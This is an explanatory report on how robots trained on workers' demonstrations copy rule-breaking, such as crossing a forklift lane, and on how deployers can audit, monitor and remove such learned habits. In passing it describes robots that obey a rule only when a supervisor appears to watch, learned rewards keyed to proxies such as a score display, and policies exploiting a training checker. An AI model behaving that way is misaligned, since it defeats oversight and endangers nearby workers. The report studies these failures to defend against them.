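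In their main example, a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase of water in its path. If the robot's reward function covers only boxes, it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract covers only boxes walks around the vase, because they expect that breaking it would lead to a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. The law and shared customs have added this unwritten term to the contract. They also add terms that protect the worker, who doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks them out.

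Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that robots need some way to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, rather than a fixed list of such norms programmed by engineers. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody would care if the robot broke the vase, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients may object. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test a robot that makes such predictions.

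On this shift, the proposal could lead the robot into the forklift lane. An instruction to move 250 boxes an hour doesn't mention forklifts, so a newcomer learns whether to cross the lane by watching colleagues, who cross without anyone objecting. A robot that predicted the reactions of the people around it would conclude that crossing is fine, but a safety inspector or an injured driver's family would react very differently. So someone has to choose whose norms the robot should use to fill in what the employer's instructions leave out.

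### The rule and the people it protects

Whoever wrote the lane rule may know about accidents at hundreds of sites, while the worker knows about 80 crossings that ended well. The rule also limits what the employer can demand. Without it, a worker who used the walkway despite the quota could justify that only as a personal preference.

It also represents people who made no demonstration. *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of first-person recordings from industrial settings, let the people wearing the cameras review and remove their data, but notes that such cameras may also capture other people at the scene. In the warehouse footage, those people include the forklift driver. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of how household robots handle conflicting values, counts people as stakeholders if they are present or materially affected, a standard that gives the driver a strong claim.

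But people nearby may disagree. The driver wants the robot on the walkway, while a colleague carrying a tray there may want it anywhere else. If each had a veto, the robot might have no route left.

Following the written rule literally also has problems. If pallets block the walkway, for example, the robot can only stop. People are used to making exceptions, even to well-established rules such as not jumping a queue. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected judgements about when queue-jumping is acceptable. Similarly, a sensible safety manager might let the robot cross if the forklifts were parked and switched off.

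But a rule is useful partly because other people can rely on it. A driver who trusts that robots never enter the lane may not slow down near the packing table. If the robot makes its own exceptions, the driver has to watch for it all the time, even if each exception is reasonable. The safety manager should therefore define the exceptions in advance and tell the drivers about them.

The rule should also outrank a supervisor's order to hurry. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse while expressing concern, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly, and people rate how appropriate each response is. In the lane case, the robot could similarly refuse and offer to take the walkway, arriving eight seconds later, which is a fairly small delay for the supervisor.

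### Keeping different intentions apart

Technical methods can at least stop engineers from blending these views by accident. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) proposes that differences between demonstrations may reflect different goals rather than noise. It sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns a separate reward function for each. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of groups, which share a set of learned features. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) sorts the demonstrations before fitting any rewards and shows that this gives nearly optimal results if the kinds of behaviour are distinct enough.

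If eight of the ten workers always cross and two never do, a single reward function describes someone who crosses on 80% of trips, which none of them does. Fitting two groups instead gives a k below 8 for the crossers and above 8 for the others, so the company can see that its workers differ. The method doesn't show why they differ or which group the robot should follow, and if the company chooses the larger group, the robot again learns to cross the lane. Both groups consist of workers because the managers recorded nothing.

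To include the safety manager's intentions, engineers have to combine the footage with another source, usually by multiplying the probabilities that the two sources give to each value of k. Suppose the estimate of k is 5.2 seconds from the footage and 60 seconds from the safety manager, each with a standard deviation of half a second. The combined estimate is 32.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35 seconds. The robot would treat this figure as very reliable, although it is about 55 of the original standard deviations away from both estimates.

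Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, discuss this problem using Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one source must be misleading, so they want the robot to become less certain. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works as follows:

1. Choose at random how much weight each of the two reward functions gets.
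2. Simulate behaviour in which that share of the runs follows each reward function.
3. Use IRL to find a single reward function that explains the mixture.
4. Repeat, and keep the whole range of results.

With β at 0.5, the worker's reward function produces crossings on 80% of trips and the safety manager's on almost none. An even mixture of the two produces crossings on 40%, so k is about 8.8 and the robot slightly favours the walkway. If more than 62.5% of the runs follow the worker's reward function, k falls below 8 and the robot favours the lane. The robot's uncertainty about the route reflects the disagreement between the worker and the safety manager.

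Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a robot acting on any of the resulting reward functions does at least as well, by the true standard, as one acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is of little use if the worse original sends the robot in front of a forklift. The worker's and the shift manager's views both favour the lane, so if engineers combine them, every resulting reward function will favour it too.

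The uncertainty is more useful if the robot can ask someone. In a small simulated kitchen, a robot was unsure whether to make cake or toast. The researchers wanted it to prepare the dough, which both require, and then stop. Their method was among the best at keeping either option from dominating, though the robot sometimes did nothing. The box-carrying robot could similarly pick up the box and wait for an answer before choosing a route.

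*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together narrow down a hidden reward function further than either does alone if each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. This applies when both sources concern the same reward function, as with footage of one worker in two buildings, but it doesn't help when the worker and the safety manager want different things.

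### One robot with several people to serve

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot updates its beliefs about the goal by watching what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses this set-up. Earlier work mostly handled about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰. This is progress in working out what one person wants, but the game assumes that someone has already chosen that person, so it doesn't settle whether the robot should follow the worker's, the employer's or the rule-maker's intentions.

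*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people with different goals. The robot infers what each person wants and maximises a *social welfare function*, which combines their interests into one score. This function might add up everyone's gains and losses, or measure only how the worst-off person does.

In the warehouse, adding up everyone's gains and losses can give the opposite answer from considering only whoever does worst. Compared with the walkway, a crossing is worth 8 − 5.2 = 2.8 seconds to the worker. Suppose a forklift is in the lane on half of the trips and its driver loses four seconds by braking, or two seconds a trip on average. The sum is +0.8 seconds, so the robot crosses. If the robot considers only whoever does worst, it uses the walkway, because the driver loses two seconds on an average crossing. With a second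 driver who has the same loss, the sum is −1.2 seconds, and the robot uses the walkway under both methods. The result depends on whose interests the score includes and how it combines them, so engineers have to decide both before the calculation starts.

People may also exaggerate to influence the robot. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that a robot can remove every incentive to mislead it only by letting one person decide, limiting itself to two outcomes, or choosing at random between procedures of these kinds. The lane and the walkway are two outcomes, so nobody could gain by lying in a majority vote. But the eight workers who cross would outvote the two who don't, and the forklift driver might not have a vote.

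Workers have less reason to exaggerate when they are doing real work. Fickinger and colleagues show that people demonstrate honestly if the consequences of their own work matter enough to them compared with what the robot does later. In a simple vote with three people and three options, giving the demonstration's own outcome and the robot's later choice equal weight reduces the share of situations open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. A worker who has to meet today's quota has a strong reason not to exaggerate to influence a future robot, which is an advantage of shift footage over staged recordings. But the footage is an honest record of what the worker does under a quota, which the robot may not have.

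### Who should decide what

These methods can show that workers differ, that a quota is a poor guide to its purpose, or that a compromise represents nobody's view, but not that the safety manager has the right to overrule the shift manager. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists face a similar limit, because individual preferences alone don't add up to a coherent measure of social welfare, so people must also judge collectively which values to pursue.

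Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. In the warehouse, the safety manager had the right to decide about the lane, but the worker at the packing table chose the route. Once a robot carries the boxes, much of the real authority passes to whoever selects its training data and writes its instructions, possibly an engineer abroad who doesn't know the lane exists.

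The deployer could instead divide the decisions openly. Workers would have the most influence over technique, such as how to grip a torn box. The employer would set the goal, which is to get goods to the dock rather than to record scans, and the safety rule would limit how anyone pursues it. The rule should take priority because it prevents injuries that may be permanent, whereas the employer can change a quota at any time, and because it protects people who never agreed to the quota. Trips would take 6.4 seconds longer than the present average. An employer who finds that too slow can ask the safety manager to move the walkway, and the drivers can comment before anything changes.

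Workers also need a way to challenge the rule, since they may be the first to notice that it is out of date. A formal consultation may not be enough. In the study by Kernan Freire and colleagues, the workers' council approved the project, yet operators put a sticker over a camera meant to track people's movements anonymously. The researchers concluded that operators may not feel safe objecting openly.

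When the walkway is blocked at night, the shift manager is nearby but wants the boxes moved, while the safety manager may be at home asleep. Before the first night shift, the deployer should decide which of them the robot calls and what it does with the box if nobody answers.

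## How a deployer can audit what was learned

Deciding that the robot must keep out of the forklift lane doesn't ensure that it will. The robot may still cross the lane even if the robot company believes it has filtered out the crossings and the robot uses the walkway throughout a demonstration for visiting managers. A deployer can get better evidence by working through the steps in this table.

| Step | What the auditor needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
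|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the recordings | Footage, quotas, pay terms and the site's written rules | A violation rate for each rule | Habits from footage the auditor never sees |
| Trace a behaviour to its sources | The policy's weights, its training data and some test runs | A ranking of demonstrations by their effect on the behaviour | Effects that many demonstrations share |
| Run paired tests | The robot and a controlled copy of the site | The conditions in which the robot breaks a rule | Rare conditions that nobody thought to test |
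| Inspect the reward function | The reward function, if there is one | The cues that raise or lower the reward | Errors in situations outside the comparison |
| Monitor the robot in service | Sensors and an explicit rule | A record of breaches, and sometimes a chance to prevent them | Breaches of rules that nobody programmed in |

### What the recordings contain

For each batch of footage, the auditor should find out who the workers were, what quota they had that day, whether their pay depended on output, and what the site's written safety rules were at the time. A data vendor several steps removed from the warehouse may not know. The auditor should record any information the vendor can't supply, because without the quota nobody can tell whether the workers were crossing under pressure.

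Reviewers then watch a random sample of trips and mark each breach of a written rule, along with anything that might excuse it, such as pallets on the walkway. A rule's violation rate should count only the trips on which the rule applied. Suppose workers must wait for the driver's wave whenever a forklift is near. If a forklift is near on 50 of 1,000 trips and workers fail to wait on 40 of those 50, the violation rate is 80%, not 4%. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, similarly scores safety per occasion on which a rule applies.

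A random sample of 400 trips would estimate the 80% crossing rate to within about four percentage points if the trips were independent, but they often aren't. If the footage shows only ten workers and each always takes the same route, 400 trips are little more informative about the wider workforce than ten would be, and the margin of error is about 25 points. Sampling a few trips from each of many workers therefore gives a better estimate than sampling many trips from a few workers.

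Reviewers' mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If 1% of trips contain a violation and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of the others, about two-thirds of the flagged trips contain no violation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, recommends reporting how often two reviewers agree and how many labels that figure is based on.

If workers break a rule in 80% of the sampled demonstrations, a policy that always takes the most likely action can break it 100% of the time, so the workers' violation rate does not predict the robot's. The sample also leaves out whatever the underlying model learned earlier from thousands of hours of other people's work.

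### Tracing a crossing to its demonstrations

If the robot crosses the lane in a test, the auditor can try to find out which demonstrations taught it to. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the policy several times and score each run, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
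2. For each action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered its probability.
3. Multiply these effects by the score of the run and average them over all the runs.

A demonstration gets a low rank if it mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the recordings and picked it up first in the rest, and the trained policy always slid it. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and the robot failed every time. After they retrained it on the demonstrations that CUPID ranked highest, it succeeded on 84% to 88% of attempts. Two methods that favoured consistent-looking demonstrations gave lower scores to the pick-up recordings, and robots trained on their selections kept sliding the bin.

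In another experiment, the robot often pulled a book out horizontally because the background was white, even when a second book was stacked on top. Rebalancing the data with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. The white background was a cue for the robot's behavior, like the supervisor's absence in the warehouse footage.

For a lane audit, the auditor would have to change the scores in step 1. Every crossing ends in a delivery, so scoring by deliveries would make the crossing demonstrations look harmless. If runs that enter the lane score −1 and all others +1, the demonstrations that encourage crossing should rank lowest. Agia and colleagues didn't test this, but their formula works with any score for a run. It also works when every run is a failure, as with the bin, so an auditor could use it on a robot that always crosses.

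The ranking is more trustworthy than the estimated size of each effect. If a behaviour clone crosses on 80% of trips because 80 of its 100 demonstrations do, deleting one crossing lowers the rate to 79 in 99, a drop of 0.2 points. Adding up 80 such drops suggests that deleting every crossing would lower the rate to 64%, but it would fall to zero. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores interactions of this kind.

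*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) avoids new robot runs. It fits a *datamodel*, which predicts a policy's performance by adding up a score for each demonstration in its training set. One way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and work out which demonstrations go with better performance. DataMIL measures performance by how well each policy predicts a small set of target demonstrations. Across 50 simulated tasks, policies trained on the highest-scoring data did 10% better than those trained on data chosen by the best earlier selection methods.

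If the target demonstrations in the warehouse are ordinary shift footage, four-fifths of them will show workers crossing the lane, and the datamodel will favour crossings. The auditor would need to record people using the walkway and make those recordings the target. Dass and colleagues also found that the highest- and lowest-scoring demonstrations typically look alike, so reviewers probably could not have identified the harmful ones by eye.

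Scoring a full dataset with CUPID takes about as much computing as training the policy, and DataMIL takes several times as much. CUPID needed only 25 runs for each real-robot task, but those datasets had at most 160 demonstrations. A deployer usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so the robot company would have to do the tracing. A demonstration's rank shows that the robot learned to cross from it, but not why the worker crossed.

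### Tests that change one thing at a time

Even without access to the training data, a deployer can test the robot in pairs of runs that start from the same spot with the same box and differ only in the condition being tested. In simulation, the starting conditions can match exactly. For example, in *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of robot policies the same tasks and starting states. On a warehouse floor, a deployer can use tape marks to match the robot's and box's starting positions approximately.

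| Condition | How to change it | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Quota signal | Add "deliver 250 boxes an hour" to the robot's instruction | The robot gives up the rule for speed |
| Supervisor | Place a mannequin in a high-visibility vest near the table, then remove it | The robot keeps to the rule only when someone seems to be watching |
| Traffic | Leave the lane empty, then add a padded dummy forklift | The robot responds to the danger but not to the rule |
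| Gate | Close a gate across the lane, then open it | The gate was keeping the robot out |

The quota test changes the robot's instruction, whereas lifting the workers' quota helps explain why they cross. Like the quota test, *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, varies the instruction. It runs four policies with the ordinary instruction, with a general safety reminder, and with a warning specific to the scene.

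The auditor analyses a paired test by looking at the pairs in which the two runs differed. Suppose the deployer runs 20 pairs, each with one run with the mannequin and one without. In ten pairs, the robot takes the same route both times. In nine, it crosses only when the mannequin is absent, and in one, it crosses only when the mannequin is present. If the mannequin made no difference, a split of at least nine to one in that direction would happen about 1% of the time. But a deployer who tests four conditions against 12 rules makes 48 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three of them will look significant by chance, so any surprising result needs to be checked with a fresh set of runs.

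A floor sensor or a remote camera should record the route, so that no engineer taking notes stands in for the supervisor.

Changing one condition at a time also misses combinations. The robot might cross only when the supervisor is away, the lane is empty and the gate is open. Tests that start from a supervised, busy lane and change one condition would then never show it crossing. Four conditions with two settings each make 16 combinations. Testing each combination 20 times would take 320 trips, or less than two hours of walking at 20 seconds a trip, plus the time to reset the scene. Each setting of each condition would be tested in 160 of those trips.

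### How many trials are enough

If the robot never crosses in n independent trials, the highest crossing rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the robot makes no crossings in 300 trials, the upper limit p on its crossing rate is about 1%. A robot that makes 1,000 trips a day could therefore pass the test and still cross about ten times a day. One crossing in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

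| Crossing rate to rule out, at 1,000 trips a day | Trials needed without a crossing |
|---|---|
| 10 a day | About 300 |
| 1 a day | About 3,000 |
| 1 a year | About 1.1 million |

The test in the last row would require one robot to walk day and night for more than eight months. If even one crossing a year is too many, the deployer needs a barrier or an independent stop, because they can't realistically run enough tests to show that the robot crosses less often than that.

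These figures assume independent trials, but 300 trips from the same spot in the same light may tell the deployer little more than one trip would. If the deployer tests 30 situations ten times each and the robot always behaves the same way within a situation, only 30 of the trials are independent, and the limit is 9.5%.

Random trials can also miss a dangerous situation. A situation that occurs on one trip in 500, such as a blocked walkway on an unsupervised night shift, has a 55% chance of not occurring in 300 trips. The auditor should therefore stage such situations and report the results separately from those of the random trials.

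### Inspecting a learned reward function

If a robot was trained with IRL or a learned reward, an auditor can check its reward function for mistakes before the robot moves. A robot trained only by behaviour cloning has no reward function to check.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used *saliency maps*, which show the parts of an image that affect the reward most, to guess what the reward function was responding to. They then tested the guess with images they had altered by hand.

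In a simple grid world, the correct reward was one point for reaching a goal square and zero otherwise. The learned reward matched it closely in ordinary play, but the saliency map looked wrong. Erasing the goal from the image brought the learned reward close to one, as if the agent had arrived. With two goals in the image, the reward was close to zero, even though the agent was standing on one of them. The network had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, because an agent standing on the goal covers it up. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display.

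These networks had trained on the correct reward for each step, which is much easier than inferring it from workers. A warehouse reward function might similarly respond to the green light on the dock's barcode scanner instead of the box. The auditor could edit an image to show the light without a box and see whether the reward rises. Adding and removing forklifts, floor paint and supervisors in the images would test the lane rule.

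Some mistakes found this way have little effect on the robot. The faulty grid-world reward still trained an agent that did almost as well as one trained on the correct reward, even with a second goal added. But the agent would have failed badly in a world with an object that removed the goals, because it would have gone straight to that object.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a single number, the EPIC distance, for how much two reward functions differ. The calculation first removes *shaping*, meaning rewards that cancel out over time and don't change the best behaviour. It then evaluates both functions on the same sample of moments and finds their correlation, ρ. The distance is

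√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is zero for equivalent reward functions and one for opposite ones.

The measured distance between a learned reward function and the correct one depends on which moments the auditor samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function for a maze that was correct except at one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward was higher than at the goal. A robot trained on this function did very badly. On moments from an expert's runs, the function's distance from the correct reward was only 0.00005, because the expert never went near that spot. On a mixture of expert and random runs, the distance was 0.397.

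The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the penalty for a crossing is 5.2 seconds in the learned reward and 60 in the safety manager's. A simple way to compare the two is by their totals for whole trips, which Gleave and colleagues used as a rougher alternative to EPIC. If the sample contains only walkway trips, the distance is zero, since both functions just count seconds there. If half the trips cross the lane and trip times on each route vary by about two seconds, the distance is about 0.87. An auditor who uses only recordings of careful workers would therefore miss the difference that matters, which is the size of the crossing penalty.

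Later researchers found further weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside the data it was trained on, where the reward's values are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss for robots that optimise perfectly. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues showed in *STARC* (2023) that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case loss when the robot may follow any policy. Their own measures give both limits but require knowing how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

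Each of these measures needs a trustworthy reward function for comparison, which a deployer seldom has. The safety manager's 60-second penalty could serve as the reference for the lane, but it would test only that rule. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a reference, agreement between reward functions learned by different methods is some evidence that they are right. That evidence would be weak here, because most of the methods would learn from the same 80 crossings to treat the lane as acceptable.

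### What automatic checkers can judge

A person can watch 400 clips but not 1,000 trips a day for a year, so deployers will want software to do most of the checking. Wan and colleagues group checkers by who or what supplies the judgement, and find that judgements that take less time and fewer resources tend to reveal less about the task.

| Source of the judgement | Warehouse example | Main weakness |
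|---|---|---|
| A person | A reviewer who watches clips | Slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent |
| A written rule | A floor sensor that reports any robot over the line | Covers only what the rule describes, and the sensor can be wrong |
| A trained model | A vision-language model that answers whether a trip looked safe | May be inaccurate at a new site |
| The robot's own signals | An alarm that sounds when the policy is unsure of its next action | Measures the policy's confidence and not the outcome |

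An alarm based on the policy's uncertainty would be nearly useless for this lane, because a policy trained on many crossings will have low uncertainty about making another.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 automatic evaluators on videos of real robots. The best ones ranked whole attempts well enough to help people select or filter them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable and tended to follow how far along an attempt was more closely than whether the task was getting done. None of the 27 indicated when the camera view left out the decisive evidence, so an evaluator whose video shows only the dock might approve a delivery without any evidence of the route taken. Liang and colleagues also report that Tian and colleagues, using a real robot, found that learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour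 that people rejected.

If the robot company used a checker as the reward in training, the deployer should audit with different checkers. Training pushes the robot towards behaviour the checker wrongly accepts, so the robot's score can rise without any real improvement. Wan and colleagues suggest comparing the gain on the training checker with the gain on an independent panel. If the first is 30 points and the second is six, the panel confirms a fifth of the improvement.

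### Watching the robot at work

Some monitors can also correct or stop the robot. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes one for robot arms that learned by imitation. It gives each moment a score based on whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A network then predicts the lowest score the robot will get during the rest of the task. If the prediction is below zero, the monitor adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction is positive, and stops the robot if ten steps aren't enough.

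Ahmed and Begum trained the monitor on about 500 runs in a virtual copy of the workspace, where it could learn what failure looks like without breaking anything. About 40% of the runs failed. They then tested the monitor on two tasks with objects up to 5 centimetres out of place or turned by up to 30 degrees.

| Test | Success without the monitor | Success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a candy from clutter, simulated | 20% | 100% of 200 |
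| Move an object to a bowl, simulated | 23.3% | 100% of 200 |
| Pick a candy from clutter, real robot | 25% | 100% of 50 |
| Move an object to a bowl, real robot | 20% | 100% of 50 |

These results are impressive, but 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. In a separate test, the monitor passed 0.84% of unsafe moments as safe and raised a false alarm on 1.58% of safe ones. It gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average. A robot walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 60 centimetres in that time, so a similar monitor for the lane would have to act well before the painted line to keep the robot out of the forklifts' path.

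Ahmed and Begum use "safety" to mean assurance that the robot will carry out the task as demonstrated. The box carrier's crossing would pass all three checks, because the box stays visible and firmly held and the lane is the most familiar part of the training data. The walkway might even look more suspicious than the lane because it appears in fewer recordings. Ahmed and Begum note that engineers can add criteria for a particular task. A deployer could therefore add the robot's distance from the lane, but somebody would have to know that the lane matters.

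Crossing the lane to deliver a box is an example of what *SafeStage* calls an *unsafe success*, and such successes are common. Fan and colleagues added safety checks to existing simulated tests, looking for excessive force, objects knocked out of place, and cups tilted far enough to spill. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one of these limits on 18% to 28% of runs. In a harder set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. The scenes contained no people, and some of the limits are strict (moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a breach), so the percentages don't measure how often people would be injured.

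A policy that succeeds more often isn't necessarily safer. *SafeManip* found that the most capable policies often had the highest rate of violations in situations where a safety rule applied. Its checks use exact positions from the simulator, but a real warehouse would have to estimate them with sensors. *SafeStage* also counts hazards that remain after the robot has finished, such as a box left sticking out into the lane.

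For a single known rule, a floor sensor with a fixed boundary is probably better than a learned monitor. It doesn't depend on what the policy learned, and it adds to the test data. Three days at 1,000 trips a day provide about as many trials as the second row of the sample-size table requires. The deployer still has to measure the sensor's errors. If the robot crosses the boundary once in 1,000 trips and the sensor wrongly reports a crossing on 1% of the others, about ten of every 11 alarms will be false, and staff may start to ignore them. Each log entry should also record how close the nearest forklift was, because entering an empty lane and stepping out in front of a moving forklift require different responses.

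### What standards and laws require

In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014), Eder, Harper and Leonards noted that the safety guidance then in preparation didn't suit robots that learn, because it expected the robot, the workplace and the task to be in their final form before anyone assessed the risks. They also warned that a safe demonstration doesn't guarantee a safe copy. In one experiment they discuss, a robot learned from a person to swing up a pendulum, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's. A learned task may therefore need a new safety assessment even if the worker did nothing wrong.

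The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of that guidance. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the workspace. Both parts require manufacturers and integrators to assess risks and provide dependable safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits. A robot that travels around a warehouse may need to meet other standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks. ISO 10218 does not require anyone to examine the demonstrations behind a learned policy, and it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

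The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and places most of its duties on manufacturers. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Whether these rules cover a policy that stops learning before the sale is debatable. Even if they don't, a manufacturer that excludes the forklift lane from the defined movement space would give the deployer a specific limit to test. An outside body must assess machine learning that performs a safety function, but a manufacturer can avoid this by leaving safety functions to conventional sensors and stops.

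The regulation's rules on technical files come closest to covering the training data. For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation processes. This description could be accurate without mentioning that most of the workers broke a rule, so it doesn't replace an audit. Deployers who retrain a robot on their own footage may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the retraining creates a new hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee and that calls for new protective measures.

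The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to examine training data for biases that could affect health and safety. Many warehouse robots may fall outside that class, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this requirement.

In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, including one that requires permanent aisles to be marked, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. None of this requires an audit of training demonstrations. An audit that finds crossings could help show that the employer knew about the hazard, which gives a nervous employer a reason not to audit. Avoiding the audit would offer little protection, because a hazard can also count as recognised if the industry knows about it,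 and warehouse operators know that forklifts injure people.

A deployer who wants the recordings checked will mostly have to arrange it by contract, preferably before buying the robot. The contract could require the company to report how often the recorded workers broke each rule and what quotas they had to meet, to trace the source of any unsafe behaviour the deployer finds, and to give notice before it changes the robot's policy.

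## Removing a copied violation and checking that it is gone

Suppose the audit finds that the warehouse robot heads for the forklift lane on 80% of its trips and traces the habit to the 80 recorded crossings. There are four main remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The company trains a new policy without the crossings | The original data and a full training run | The new policy loses skills that the crossings also taught |
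| Add corrections | People show the robot what to do where it goes wrong | Hours of human work | The old crossings keep the habit alive |
| Edit the policy | A short extra training run changes the robot's choice of route | Labelled examples and access to the policy's weights | The edit damages other skills, or the habit partly returns |
| Add a safety filter | Separate software checks each action before it reaches the motors | Sensors and a definition of what is unsafe | The filter ignores dangers that nobody specified |

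### Retraining without the crossings

A behaviour clone trained on only the 20 walkway trips has no example of entering the lane, so it should almost never do so. But reviewers have to find every crossing. If they miss four of the 80, the new policy learns from 24 trips, four of them crossings, and enters the lane on about 17% of its own trips. Companies also often retrain only the last stage of a large pretrained model, which leaves in place whatever the model learned earlier from other people's footage.

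Deleting a trip also deletes the good work in it. If the two careful workers happened to carry only small boxes, the new robot will have no examples of lifting a large one. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of this kind in a simulated task with four possible routes past pillars. The original policy completed the task 86% of the time, but policies retrained on a single route averaged 75%. The warehouse company could reduce the loss by cutting only the part of each trip where the worker chooses and crosses the lane, and keeping the lifting and stacking.

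*RaC* (2025) points out that expert demonstrations rarely cover failures and unfamiliar situations. A robot trained only on clean recordings of walkway trips might not know what to do if a passing trolley pushed it over the line. The company should therefore also record a few trips that start in the lane and leave it, with the forklifts parked.

Retraining is harder if the robot keeps learning on the job. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that several people corrected in turn, then tried to remove one person's influence. Because the people were also simulated, the researchers could rerun everything without that person and see how the robot should have turned out. Deleting the person's corrections and retraining on the rest all at once did not reproduce that result, mainly because it lost the order of training. Repeating the remaining sessions in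 their original order came as close as random variation allowed.

That worked when people corrected the robot by taking full control. When they only nudged it, each recorded correction contained part of the robot's own action, and the person whose data was being removed had helped shape that action. For moderate nudges, no method that Pathak and Krishna tested fully removed that person's influence. If a night-shift worker teaches the robot to use the lane and a day-shift worker then nudges it slightly, deleting the night-shift data won't remove everything the night-shift worker taught.

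### Adding corrections

In a common procedure called DAgger, the robot attempts the task, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the company trains the policy on what the person did. *Recova* (2026) reports that this raised a robot's average success rate across its tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

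Those robots were failing at their tasks, whereas the box carrier is competently doing something forbidden. If the 80 crossings stay in the training data with equal weight, the company needs 61 new walkway trips just to make the walkway the most likely choice. If the robot samples its actions according to their probabilities, the company needs 7,900 new trips, or about 44 hours of walking, to bring the crossing rate down to 1%.

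Pathak and Krishna observed that old data can keep a robot's habit going. One simulated person had taught a robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, and everyone who corrected it afterwards preferred the other. At first, the robot used the unwanted gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot trained without that person. After eight more rounds of corrections, the difference was still 10 points. When the researchers also deleted the person's old corrections from the retraining data, the difference fell to one point.

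The timing of a correction matters too. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) found that robots trained on corrections given after an error often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. A person who waits until the robot is in the lane to steer it out might teach it to step in and come back. Corrections given before the error produced fewer of these movements in every setting tested, so the person should take over at the packing table, before the robot enters the lane.

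### Editing the trained policy

Wang and colleagues' method, MoRE, changes which way of doing a task a policy chooses. One of their examples is a robot that has learned to hand over a knife both handle first and blade first. The method has four steps:

1. Label examples of each way of doing the task.
2. Train a small network, the classifier, to tell from the policy's internal signals or predicted actions which way it is about to choose.
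3. Adjust the policy until the classifier predicts the wanted way, while also training on good examples so that the policy keeps its skill.
4. Discard the classifier and run the policy as before.

The third step changes the unwanted examples only at moments when the robot could still go either way. In the warehouse, that means at the packing table, not halfway across the lane. Each edit took fewer than 500 training steps. Across four simulated tasks, the share of runs that finished in the wanted way rose from about 40% to 84%, compared with 88% after retraining. The edit can also use recordings of the robot's own behaviour, so a deployer who has the weights but not the original footage could try it. Wang and colleagues say the method is not a certified safety layer.

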